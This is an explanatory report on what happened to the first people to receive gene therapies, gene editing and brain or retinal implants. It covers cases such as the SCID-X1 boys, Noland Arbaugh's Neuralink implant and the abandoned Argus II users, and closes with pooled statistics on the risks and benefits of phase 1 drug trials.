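
The first clear cures came in boys with SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves infants with almost no immune system. Most die before age two unless they receive a bone marrow transplant. Starting in 1999, doctors in Paris and later London treated 20 boys who had no well-matched donor. They took stem cells from each boy's marrow, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells to his body.

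At least 17 of the 20 developed a working immune system, and many could live at home and go to school. Five developed leukaemia two to six years after treatment, four in Paris and one in London. In most of these five, the vector had inserted itself near LMO2, a gene that can drive the growth of blood cells. One boy died of leukaemia, and chemotherapy put the other four into remission.

Gene therapy still compared well with these boys' alternatives. Without treatment, nearly all would have died. The other option was a half-matched transplant from a parent, which roughly a quarter of infants did not survive at the time. A one in four chance of leukaemia was probably worth accepting for most of these boys, though it would be terrible for a child who was otherwise well. Researchers had known that an insertion could cause cancer but thought it unlikely, and their tests in mice had not changed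 their minds. They later redesigned the vectors to make them less likely to switch on nearby genes.

The redesign did not remove the risk. Some patients developed blood cancers in trials of a gene therapy for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a brain disease that disables boys and then kills them. However, 94% of patients had no decline in neurological function six years after treatment, according to Mass General Brigham.

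AAV was supposed to be safer because it rarely inserts itself into chromosomes. But in May 2026, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported a brain tumour in a boy who had received AAV four years earlier for severe mucopolysaccharidosis type I, a disease in which harmful sugars build up in the body. Pieces of the vector had joined a gene called PLAG1 in the tumour cells. Surgeons removed the tumour, and the study's abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, describes the boy's cognitive function as advanced for his age. He has probably gained from the treatment so far, despite the tumour.

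Doctors also found masses on the spines of five people who had received a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a related disease. In 2026, the FDA halted that programme for the second time (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). Zolgensma, which saved infants with spinal muscular atrophy, may have late side effects too. Its maker, Novartis, confirmed nine reports of tumours in treated patients (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). These reports do not show that the therapy caused the tumours, and doctors have treated thousands of children with it. Even if the drug caused all nine, an infant with the most severe form of the disease would still be far better off taking it, though a patient with a milder form has more reason to worry.

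### Victoria Gray and KJ Muldoon

Gene editing changes a gene that is already in the cell. In July 2019, Victoria Gray, a 34-year-old mother from Mississippi, became the first person in the United States to receive it for sickle cell disease. In this disease, misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels, which causes severe pain, damages organs, and shortens life. Before treatment, Gray had about seven severe pain crises a year.

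Her doctors collected her blood stem cells and edited them in a laboratory with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The edit let her cells make a form of haemoglobin that people normally stop producing after infancy. The treatment needed no virus, but she first needed chemotherapy, which carries risks of infection and infertility, to clear space in her bone marrow. She developed a serious blood infection, recovered, and then stopped having severe crises.

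The FDA approved the treatment in December 2023. By then, 29 of the 31 patients whom researchers had followed for long enough had gone at least a year without a severe crisis. Gray seems to have been better off going first than waiting for approval. At her earlier rate, she could have expected about 30 more crises while she waited, any of which might have done lasting damage.

KJ Muldoon could not have waited. He was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which, like Gelsinger's disease, lets ammonia build up in the blood. About half of infants with the disease die early in life. In about six months, his doctors and their collaborators designed a treatment for his particular mutation. It used base editing, a version of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

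The editor reached KJ's liver in tiny fat droplets called lipid nanoparticles. These don't provoke immunity the way a virus does, so the doctors could start with a very low dose in February 2025 and give two larger ones later. He had no serious adverse events in early follow-up and could tolerate more protein in his diet, according to *自闭症基因治疗，距离真正能用还有多远？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). He went home in June 2025. He still needed some medication, and nobody knows how long the benefit will last, but without the treatment he would have risked brain damage while waiting for a liver transplant.

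### The first child to receive CAP-002

In September 2025, a girl under four became the first person to receive CAP-002, an AAV gene therapy made by the California company Capsida. She had a mutation in STXBP1, a gene that brain cells need to communicate. The mutation had caused seizures since she was ten days old. She had learned to walk but could not speak. She took two drugs for her seizures, but no treatment addressed their cause.

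Most AAVs cannot cross from the blood into the brain in useful amounts. Capsida had changed the capsid to attach to the protein ADAM15 on the cells lining the brain's blood vessels, so that those cells would carry it across. In monkeys, the modified capsid delivered the gene to more than 70% of neurons in important brain regions. Fierce Biotech's *Capsida pauses phase 1 gene therapy trial after child dies* reports that the company had also designed the capsid to avoid the liver, where earlier therapies had caused problems.

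*The New England Journal of Medicine* published a report of the case on December 2, 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *又一女童基因治疗后死亡，顶刊披露* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, the girl tolerated the infusion well. Within 24 hours she was flushed, vomiting, drowsy and trembling. At 48 hours she was struggling to breathe, and doctors moved her to intensive care. A scan an hour later showed widespread brain swelling. Fluid then leaked from blood vessels throughout her body, and she died about 65 hours after the infusion.

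The autopsy found that the vector had collected in the lining of her blood vessels, especially in the brain and lungs. The lining had broken down in the postcapillary venules, tiny vessels that help control how much fluid leaves the blood. There was no clear sign of the vector in the surrounding brain tissue, so the damage came before the treatment could have worked. The autopsy found none of the usual signs of a death caused by AAV, such as immune cells invading her organs, widespread clots or serious liver damage.

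The girl's dose was 38 trillion vector copies per kilogram, about half the highest dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. Before the trial, Capsida had given monkeys 38, 59 or 74 trillion per kilogram, and every animal survived to the planned end of the study with no abnormality that the researchers linked to the drug. Most of the serious reactions to AAV had occurred at doses above 100 trillion.

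After her death, researchers repeated the animal tests with higher doses and different preventive drugs, and examined the monkeys' brains three days after treatment. They found local brain swelling, and one monkey died, as 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026) reports. The original team had examined its animals months after treatment, when any brief swelling could have healed. But the researchers changed the dose, the drugs and the timing together, so the new tests cannot show which change exposed the problem. Timing alone cannot explain the difference, because no monkey died in the original tests, even at about twice the girl's dose. Humans may be more sensitive, perhaps because their blood vessels carry a different amount of ADAM15.

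BioCentury's *Wilson reports fatal primate toxicity with second AAV9 variant* describes an earlier experiment in which James Wilson's laboratory gave one monkey ordinary AAV9 and another the same dose of a version with a modified capsid. Only the monkey given the modified version died. Two monkeys are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a dose that is safe with one capsid may be dangerous with another.

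Capsida planned to treat 12 children. The trial's registry entry, *A Clinical Trial of CAP-002 Gene Therapy in Pediatric Patients*, records that the death met its stopping rule, so no other child received the drug. The company also closed a trial of a Parkinson's treatment with the same capsid before anyone received it. The girl gained nothing herself, but her death may have protected the other children and the Parkinson's patients.

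### Two deaths in China

Two other children had died after gene editing earlier in 2025, but the public did not learn of their deaths until the following year.

Science Media Centre Spain's *An investigation alleges that the death of a girl in China* describes a six-year-old girl, whom journalists call Mei, as the first person to receive gene editing aimed at the brain. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, which delays development but is not normally fatal. In 2023, her parents asked Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist in Shanghai, for a custom treatment.

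Qiu's team used a base editor, as KJ's doctors did, but delivered it with AAVs. The editor was too large for one AAV, so the team split it between two, and both had to reach the same brain cell. According to *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (Palmgren, 2026), doctors at Xinhua Hospital injected trillions of virus particles into the fluid around Mei's spine. She died of thrombotic microangiopathy seven days later, on March 31, 2025.

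In this case, all four monkeys in the safety study had already developed moderate to severe liver damage, and one on a high dose also had kidney injury. The city's investigators found that Qiu's team had not promptly passed these results to the doctor in charge of the trial, according to *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (央视新闻, November 2026), a notice carried by Chinese state television. The hospital's ethics committee had asked for more safety evidence but approved the treatment without receiving it. The consent form listed severe complications but did not highlight the risk of death.

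Mei's parents had donated 5.34 million yuan (roughly $750,000) to the research, including 1.38 million for the large-animal safety tests, whose warning did not reach the trial's doctor in time. The investigators also found that members of the team had accepted about 1.06 million yuan in money and gifts from the family, most of which went to one researcher. Such payments gave the researchers a reason to go ahead, much as Genovo had in Pennsylvania, but here the money came from the patient's family.

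The ethics committee concluded two days after Mei's death that the treatment had caused it. Qiu's team published its animal work in *Nature* in February 2026 without mentioning her death or the monkeys' injuries. The public learned of her death on July 23, almost 16 months after it happened, from a joint investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that monitors research misconduct. The hospital had paid a fine of about $3,600, and nobody had offered the parents compensation, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The city's investigation later led to the dismissal of Qiu and a colleague.

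The second child was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that usually kills in early adulthood. He was the fourth and last person to receive HG302, a gene-editing therapy delivered by AAV and made by the Shanghai company HuidaGene, and he received a high dose. He died in August 2025 when his lungs failed during a severe immune reaction. *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that HuidaGene disclosed the death on August 5, 2026, after a months-long investigation by the news site STAT. The company said it had reported the death to the hospital's oversight bodies on time and had submitted an analysis for publication in January.

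Private reporting of that kind does not help families who are considering other trials. The boy's parents could not have known about Mei, who had died less than five months earlier after her own AAV treatment. Knowing about her might not have changed their decision, since the public already knew that high doses of AAV had killed other patients, including boys with Duchenne.

Companies can disclose such events faster. Neurogene, a US company, gave its gene therapy to a girl with Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, on November 5, 2024. It announced her serious reaction six days later, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neurogene details new safety measures after young patient's death*. She died on November 20. The FDA let the trial continue only at a third of her dose, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Neurogene reports patient death in Rett syndrome gene therapy trial* (2024). Capsida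 also told patient groups about the CAP-002 death in the month it happened.

### Who gained and who lost

| Recipient | Outlook without the therapy | Place in the order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashanti DeSilva, 1990 | Enzyme injections available | First | Did well; benefit of the gene therapy unclear |
| Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | Mild disease, generally controlled | 18th; second at the top dose | Died after 4 days |
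| 20 boys with SCID-X1, from 1999 | Death in infancy without a transplant | First 20 | At least 17 gained immunity; 5 had leukaemia, and 1 of them died |
| Victoria Gray, 2019 | Repeated severe pain, shorter life | First US sickle cell patient | Severe crises stopped |
| Girl with Rett syndrome, 2024 | Severe lifelong disability | One of 3 at the high dose | Died after 15 days |
| KJ Muldoon, 2025 | High risk of early death | Only patient | Improved and went home |
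| Mei, 2025 | Disability, not normally fatal | Only patient | Died after 7 days |
| Boy with Duchenne, 2025 | Death in early adulthood | Fourth, at a high dose | Died |
| Girl given CAP-002, 2025 | Severe disability and seizures | First | Died after about 65 hours |

The clearest gains went to people whose diseases would soon have killed them or were already doing serious damage. Gelsinger, Mei and the girl given CAP-002 probably each lost decades of life. Sicker patients had more to gain and less to lose, but the treatments were not necessarily safer for them. Bioethicist Hank Greely, quoted in Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026), thinks such experiments should continue with more care, and warns that it is easy to be "blinded by hope". The cases described here are a skewed sample because they are the famous ones.

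Being last also looks dangerous in the table, partly because a death usually stops a trial, so the person who dies often becomes the last participant. The dose matters more than the order. In trials that raise the dose step by step, the first participants face less danger of a sudden reaction than later ones, but they are also less likely to benefit. Gelsinger, the boy with Duchenne and the girl with Rett syndrome all received high doses after other people had taken lower ones.

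Being treated later protects people only if the harm shows up before their turn. The girl given CAP-002 became ill within a day, early enough to spare the other 11 children. In the Paris trial, the first leukaemia appeared about three years after treatment began, by which time doctors had treated most of the boys.

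## What happened to the first people to receive brain and sensory implants?

Brain and sensory implants have killed far fewer of their first users than new organs or gene therapies have, and surgeons can often take them out if something goes wrong. Most of the early users whose stories are public gained something they valued, such as control of a computer or a crude form of sight. Many later lost it because the device failed, the study ended or the manufacturer ran out of money.

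### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. When a person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in patterns that depend on the intended direction and speed. These patterns usually persist after a spinal injury, which cuts the path to the muscles but leaves the brain intact.

An electrode has to be very close to a neuron to pick out its pulses. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, the engineer Douglas Weber compares the task to recording two people chatting in a packed stadium. Electrodes on the scalp mostly pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so most of the devices described here sit inside the skull.

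To calibrate a brain-computer interface (BCI), the user typically watches a moving cursor and tries to move a hand along with it. Software counts each neuron's pulses and learns which neurons fire faster for which direction. A simple decoder then estimates the intended speed as a weighted sum:

horizontal speed = (w₁ × r₁) + (w₂ × r₂) + … + (wₙ × rₙ)

Each r is a neuron's current firing rate, and each w is the weight the software has learned for that neuron. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. If an electrode shifts, it records different neurons or none, so the old weights become wrong and the cursor drifts. Newer decoders use neural networks, but they have the same weakness.

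| Risk | What goes wrong | When | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Bleeding, stroke or seizures | During the operation and the next few days | Treatment, though a bleed can do lasting damage |
| Infection | Bacteria get in, especially where a cable passes through the skin | Any time | Antibiotics or removal |
| Electrode movement | Electrodes shift away from the neurons they were recording | Often the first weeks | New software or another operation |
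| Signal loss | Scar tissue forms and materials wear out | Months to years | Recalibration, up to a point |
| Lost technical support | Nobody repairs or updates the system | When a study or company ends | Another organisation takes over |

Reducing one of these risks may do little to reduce the others. A wireless implant has no cable through the skin, which should prevent some infections, but its electrodes can still move. A working implant becomes useless if the computer that decodes its signals breaks and nobody can replace it. Safety reports focus on physical injury, so they may omit a user who loses a regained ability without being hurt.

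### The first volunteers

The earliest sensory implants lasted only weeks. In 1957, two doctors in Paris placed an electrode near the hearing nerve of a deaf man. He could hear sounds and recognise a few words, but the device broke, and so did its replacement. More than a million people have since received cochlear implants, which also stimulate that nerve.

Johnny Ray, a building contractor in his fifties, was one of the first people to control a computer through electrodes inside the brain. A stroke had left him conscious but almost unable to move or speak. In 1998, the neurologist Philip Kennedy and a surgeon in Atlanta implanted electrodes in his motor cortex. After months of practice, Ray could move a cursor across a screen and spell words at a few letters a minute. He died in 2002. An earlier volunteer had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells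 controlling the muscles. She had learned only to switch a signal on and off before the disease killed her.

Matt Nagle was 25 and paralysed from the neck down after a knife attack. In 2004 he became the first person to use a Utah array, a small grid of silicon spikes, to control a cursor. The array had 96 electrodes, and a cable ran from it through his scalp to a cart of equipment. He could open simulated emails, play a simple video game, change television channels, and open and close an artificial hand. But he needed a technician to run the system, so it did little for his daily life. Surgeons removed the array after about a year. He died in 2007 of an infection unrelated to the implant.

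### BrainGate and Synchron

Nagle was the first participant in BrainGate, which became the largest and longest-running trial of an implanted BCI. *Interim Safety Profile from the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers the 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021. They had the devices for an average of 872 days each, for a total of 12,203 days (about 33 years).

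The researchers counted 68 adverse events related to the device. Six were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of use. The most common problem was irritated skin around the connector on the scalp. Two people had brief seizures after surgery, which doctors treated easily, according to Brown University's *Clinical trials show encouraging safety profile for brain-computer interface* (2023). Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, nobody developed an infection inside the skull, and surgeons didn't have to remove any implants for safety reasons.

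This is a good record for brain surgery, but the group was small. Even if each person had a 19% chance of needing the device removed for safety, there would be about a 5% chance of no removals among 14 people. Results elsewhere were not as good. Jan Scheuermann, who was in a different study, lost her implant because of a possible infection.

Synchron, a US company, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons push a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes through the jugular vein until it rests in a large vein beside the motor cortex. A lead connects it to a unit under the skin below the collarbone. Because the electrodes stay outside the brain tissue, they record less detail than a Utah array does.

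Six people with severe paralysis of both arms received Synchron's implant in its US trial. According to MedTech Dive, the company reported no deaths or permanent increases in disability related to the device in the first year, and no serious adverse events involving the brain or blood vessels. Participants could use the implant for some digital tasks, and one man with ALS controlled his smart home with it. Even a fairly common complication could easily not occur in a group of six. The device, a mesh tube that heals into the wall of a vein, is also probably harder to remove than a grid of spikes.

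Casey Harrell, a later BrainGate participant who has ALS, gained far more than Nagle did. He enrolled in 2023, at 45, and surgeons implanted four Utah arrays with 256 electrodes in all. Before that, he could communicate at about 6.8 words a minute through people trained to understand him, or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026). The implant decodes his attempted speech with 99% accuracy, and he works full time, according to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026).

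Harrell has used the system at home almost every day for nearly two years, with no researcher in the room. He writes in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that decoding his speech was "only half of the puzzle". He also needed to control a mouse before he could work independently.

Nagle and Harrell used the same basic type of electrode, 19 years apart. Harrell had more electrodes, much better software, and the benefit of what researchers had learned from earlier volunteers. Someone with a stable spinal injury in 2004 would have done better to wait, if the only aim was a useful device. Most people with ALS live only a few years after diagnosis, so few could have waited that long.

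### Noland Arbaugh

Noland Arbaugh was 22 when a swimming accident paralysed him below the shoulders in 2016. He moved back in with his family in Yuma, Arizona, and spent most of his time in bed watching television. According to *The first person to get a Neuralink chip in his brain* (Smith, 2025), he left the house only a couple of times a year. He could use a computer by voice, or by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth, but someone had to help him into position first.

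On January 28, 2024, Arbaugh became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded. The device is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull. A surgical robot inserts its 64 flexible threads, each with 16 electrodes, into the motor cortex. Vance points out in *The Merge* that the first implant was by definition the worst the company would ever make. Arbaugh told The Week (2026) that he doubted it would work but hoped taking part would help others regardless.

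Within a week Arbaugh could move a cursor, and he was soon playing video games for hours. Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, using a game in which the player selects highlighted squares in a grid. The score is correct selections minus wrong ones, multiplied by log₂(number of squares − 1) and divided by the time taken. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth nearly 10 bits. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second, equivalent to one correct selection about every 1.2 seconds on that grid.

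About three weeks after surgery, Arbaugh began to lose control of the cursor and assumed the software was at fault. Neuralink found that 85% of the threads had moved out of position. This affected around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes, and his brain had shifted up to three times as much as the company expected, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Arbaugh heard the news on the morning he was due to demonstrate the device at Neuralink's headquarters. He wept in his van, then went ahead with the visit.

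Neuralink's engineers initially proposed another operation, but the clinical team wanted to try all the nonsurgical options first. The engineers rewrote the software to make better use of the electrodes that still worked. For a time Arbaugh could no longer click, so they let him select things by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds. He told The Week that he eventually doubled his earlier record. Arbaugh was lucky that the software evidently had so much room for improvement, because nobody knew that when the threads came out.

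News reports in May 2024, based on unnamed sources, said that Neuralink had seen threads retract in animals and had judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. If so, the company already knew about the problem Arbaugh ran into, as in Gelsinger's case, though the consequences for Arbaugh were far milder. Neuralink first publicly described the retraction of Arbaugh's threads on May 8, more than two months after it began. It apparently did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Arbaugh had also kept quiet. He told Fortune that speaking out before the engineers had a chance to fix the problem would have been "extremely rash", Business Today (2025) reported.

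Neuralink planned to place the next patient's threads 8 millimetres deep, compared with 3 to 5 millimetres for Arbaugh. Arbaugh says that no later participant has had the same problem, and that he is glad he was the one who went through the pain. Neuralink has not published the data outsiders would need to check his claim about later participants.

By 2026, Arbaugh had gone back to college to study neuroscience, started a business, given paid talks, and travelled to Paris and Dubai. "Through Neuralink, I found work," he writes on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page. He still lives with his mother and stepfather and depends on other people for physical care. The implant has not enabled him to play sport again, which is what he misses most, though he can now play fantasy sports with friends.

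Taking part also took up much of Arbaugh's time. At first he spent 8 to 10 hours a day training the software with Neuralink's staff. Months later he was still spending more than four hours a day on it, without pay, according to New Mobility's *Noland Arbaugh’s Life as the First Neuralink Recipient*.

The implant itself let Arbaugh control a computer, which made study and some kinds of work much easier. But his speaking fees and some of his travel came from being famous as the first recipient, so the thirtieth recipient shouldn't expect them. Even without the fame, he seems clearly better off than he was in 2023. It is less obvious whether he should have waited. Neuralink treated its second participant about six months later, and by then the company knew about the problem with the threads. If Arbaugh had waited until then, he would have lost those months with the implant but avoided a frightening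 failure that might have been permanent.

### What Neuralink has published

In November 2026, the FDA gave Neuralink permission for a pivotal trial called LINK, the kind of study a company uses to seek approval to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink had already given implants to more than 30 people. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company did not announce how many people would take part in LINK or how long it would run. The implant is still experimental and has not been approved for sale.

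Almost all the outcome data on those 30 people come from Neuralink itself. In October 2025, PYMNTS (2025) reported that the company had sent a paper on its first three patients to *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It would be Neuralink's first peer-reviewed paper on its human trials, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*. It does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Peer-reviewed data from a separate trial, which tries to turn imagined speech into sound, were also pending when Myle described the trial in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

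Neuralink's own figures are encouraging. About a year after Arbaugh's surgery, the first three participants were using the implant on their own for an average of 6.5 hours a day, The Debrief reported. That is good evidence that the implant helps them, since people rarely spend that long using something that doesn't. In January 2026, when there were 21 participants, LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reported no serious adverse events. Readers can't tell from that count how Neuralink classified adverse events or whether anyone has stopped using the device.

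BrainGate's safety results and Harrell's long-term results are in medical journals, though the people who ran the research wrote them. Synchron has published results from four participants in an earlier Australian trial, and an investigator presented the US results at a surgeons' conference in 2024. A person deciding whether to join LINK would know less about the first 30 recipients than about BrainGate's first 14.

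### The Argus II

The Argus II sends signals into the nervous system instead of reading signals from it. A camera on a pair of glasses passes video to a small computer, which reduces it to a pattern of 60 points. Electrodes on the retina then stimulate the surviving cells, and the user sees patches of light and dark. Second Sight, a California company, sold it to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013.

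The implant gave crude but sometimes useful sight. Terry Byland, who has implants in both eyes, said in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) that he could make out the white stripes of a crosswalk and see people move their arms. Other users suffered detached retinas or infections, or never gained the vision they had hoped for. In the main trial of 30 people, 24 still had working implants after five years.

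In July 2019, Second Sight told users it would stop making the Argus II but would keep supporting it for years. More than 350 people had received the implant. In March 2020, the company laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees. It didn't tell the users, and some found out when they needed help and nobody answered the phone. Ross Doerr, who got his implant in 2019, had expected software upgrades that would sharpen his vision, and learned from his therapist that they weren't coming.

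Users could sometimes get spare glasses or processors from a limited stock, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye. According to Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company*, they could leave the implant in until it failed, with possible medical complications, or have it removed in a potentially risky and painful operation. Doerr also had trouble getting a dental X-ray, and when his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe, so for medical imaging he was worse off than a blind person without an implant.

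These users bought an approved product, so they were early adopters only because nobody yet knew how long the company would support it. A standard trial would not have revealed the problem, because the company was still supporting everyone during the trial.

Support for an implant can continue after its developer withdraws or fails. The company that started BrainGate withdrew in 2009, and universities continued the research with public and charitable money. Science Corporation, a US company, bought another retinal implant, PRIMA, after its French developer became insolvent. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corporation won clearance to sell the device in Europe in 2026.

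PRIMA treats age-related macular degeneration, a different disease, so Argus II users could not have waited for it. Its long-term results are also incomplete. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reports that researchers could assess the vision of only 18 of the 38 recipients after three years. Of those 18, 14 could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart. The success rate is 78% among those assessed, but it would be 37% among all recipients if none of the others had improved.

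### Working implants that surgeons removed

In 2014, Ian Burkhart received an implant that sent signals from his brain to electrodes on his forearm, which made the muscles contract so he could grasp objects. He used it for more than seven years. Surgeons removed it in 2021, after the study's funding ran short and he developed an infection. He has said it was hard to regain movement in his hand and then lose it, because doctors had told him after his accident that he would never move it again.

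In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that monitored her brain and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. She used it all day, became more confident and began doing things she had avoided for years. The manufacturer, NeuroVista, then ran out of money, and the participants had to have their implants removed. Leggett resisted. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the device, and she was the last person in the trial to give it up.

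Leggett later told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that the device had become part of her, and she grieved for it. But another woman in the trial received warnings so often that they made her depressed. A safety table would list Leggett's operation, if at all, as a planned removal at the end of a study.

### Is a temporary benefit better than none?

Whether a temporary benefit leaves someone better off depends on how large it is, how long it lasts, and how much worse life is afterwards than if they had never had the device. In a hypothetical example, a woman uses an implant for two years and then lives for ten years without it. If losing it makes each of those ten years worse by a fifth of what she gained in each year of use, the gains and losses cancel out. If she recovers from the loss within a year or two, she is much better off overall.

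Nobody has measured these quantities, so the best evidence is what users say. Arbaugh feared that he had been given "a second chance at life" only to lose it, and Weber compares such a loss to going through a spinal injury twice. Yet even before the software fix worked, Arbaugh was willing to spend eight hours a day collecting data. Byland doesn't blame Second Sight's engineers, who he thinks did their best. Burkhart hasn't turned against the technology either, and has since campaigned for better treatment of BCI users.

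Few of the people who have spoken publicly about their implants seem to regret taking part. Their accounts may understate regret, because they chose to speak and because someone who has had brain surgery for a cause may not want to conclude that it was a mistake. Their complaints are mostly about how the benefit ended, and in several cases more money or better planning could have prolonged it. Who should pay for continued support is a question for trial design.

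Nagle could use his implant only during research sessions, so losing it changed little in his daily life. Leggett lost more because her device had helped her more, and hers is the hardest case to call a net gain. Harrell now depends on his implant for his speech and his job. Arbaugh relies on the small share of his electrodes that still work, and in 2024 he had no plans to have the threads reinserted or to get a newer model.

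## How do the odds change between the first trial and later ones?

Pooled trial results, unlike famous cases, include everyone who took part. Most of these results are for drugs. Healthy volunteers in phase 1 drug trials rarely come to serious harm. Cancer patients face much more danger, but their chance of receiving a drug that regulators later approve for their disease rises from about 1 in 80 in phase 1 to 1 in 6 in phase 2, and perhaps 1 in 3 in phase 3.

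### Healthy volunteers

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues examined 394 phase 1 studies of non-cancer drugs that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011 at its own sites in Belgium, Singapore and the United States. According to Penn Today, the studies had 11,028 participants in total, but only 4,620 different people took part, an average of 2.4 times each.

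The researchers counted 34 serious adverse events, or about 3 per 1,000 participations. They linked 11 of these to the drug, 7 to study procedures and 16 to neither. Four of the 16 happened to people taking a placebo. The chance of a serious event caused by the drug was therefore about 1 in 1,000. No drug killed a volunteer or left one with a lasting disability.

Volunteers had at least one adverse event in 64% of participations, most often a headache, drowsiness or diarrhoea. Of all adverse events, 85% were mild and about 1% were severe, meaning that they interfered significantly with daily life. There were roughly 22 severe events per 1,000 participations. A broken finger counts as severe on this scale, but it is a serious adverse event only if it has consequences such as a hospital stay or a disability.

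Emanuel concluded that claims of high risk in such trials are "essentially without empirical validity". That seems fair for studies like these, which one large company ran in specialised clinics. But volunteers who react badly to one drug are probably less likely to sign up for another, so repeat participants may make the trials look a little safer than they are for newcomers. The absence of deaths in 11,028 participations is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none even if 1 in every 3,700 participations ended in death.

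A broader review, *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants*, covers 475 published trials with 27,185 participants. At least three quarters of the trials had no serious adverse events. This is consistent with Pfizer's record. The trials averaged 57 participants, and at Pfizer's rate about 84% of trials that size would have no serious adverse events.

Medians also don't reflect the rare disasters in which one drug badly injures several volunteers at once. The review was limited to published trials, and sponsors may be slower to publish the ones that went badly.

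### Cancer patients in phase 1

Researchers usually test new cancer drugs on people who have cancer and have run out of standard treatments. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 465 phase 1 trials with 13,847 patients, sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019.

Investigators judged that treatment possibly, probably or definitely caused the deaths of 93 patients, or 0.67%, and this rate did not change noticeably over the two decades. In all, 8% of patients died of any cause while they were on a trial, mostly because their cancer progressed. Non-fatal harm was frequent. About one patient in six had a dangerous drop in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria.

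The usual measure of benefit in these trials is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours disappear or shrink by a set amount (normally at least 30% in total diameter). This rate rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19. Complete responses, in which all signs of the tumour disappear, rose from 2.5% to 4.3%.

Response rates differed widely between cancers. The rate in melanoma rose from 6.7% to 25.6%, while in colon cancer it was 7.7% at the start and 4.7% at the end. In pancreatic cancer it was under 3% over the whole period. The overall figure of 18% is therefore of little use to a patient deciding whether to join a trial.

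The response rates also leave out the third of patients whose response nobody recorded. Over the whole period, 1,133 of the 9,325 assessed patients responded, or 12.2%. If none of the unassessed patients responded, the rate among everyone who enrolled was 8.2%. The true rate is probably closer to 8.2% than to 12.2%, since patients who die or drop out before the first follow-up scan are unlikely to have been doing well.

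Few of these patients were among the first people to take a drug. Naoko Takebe, an NCI oncologist who worked on the study, told Reynolds in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials* that drug companies sponsor most first-in-human trials. The NCI mainly tests new combinations, often of drugs that people have already taken separately. Some of its trials combined only approved drugs, for a new use. Combinations produced a response in 15.8% of patients, compared with 3.5% for single drugs.

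*Barriers in phase I cancer clinical trials referrals and enrollment* reports that the response rate in NCI trials from 1991 to 2002 was 10.6% overall but 4.8% in first-in-human trials. Newer drugs may do better, but the first people to take a drug should expect worse odds than the average phase 1 patient.

### The chance of receiving a drug that works

A tumour can shrink without the patient living longer, so researchers at McGill University tried another measure, the therapeutic proportion. This is the share of trial patients who received a treatment that was later approved for their condition. The researchers used approval because it reflects a judgement about both benefit and risk.

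*Proportion of Patients in Phase I Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments* (Zhang, Fergusson and Kimmelman, 2020) examined a random sample of 1,000 phase 1 cancer trials that began between 2005 and 2010. Of the 32,582 patients, 386 (1.2%) received a drug that the FDA later approved for their cancer, at a dose that proved suitable. This is slightly worse than the 1 in 70 that Kimmelman gave at the National Academies workshop. The figure rises to 3.6% if treatments that US cancer guidelines recommend also count.

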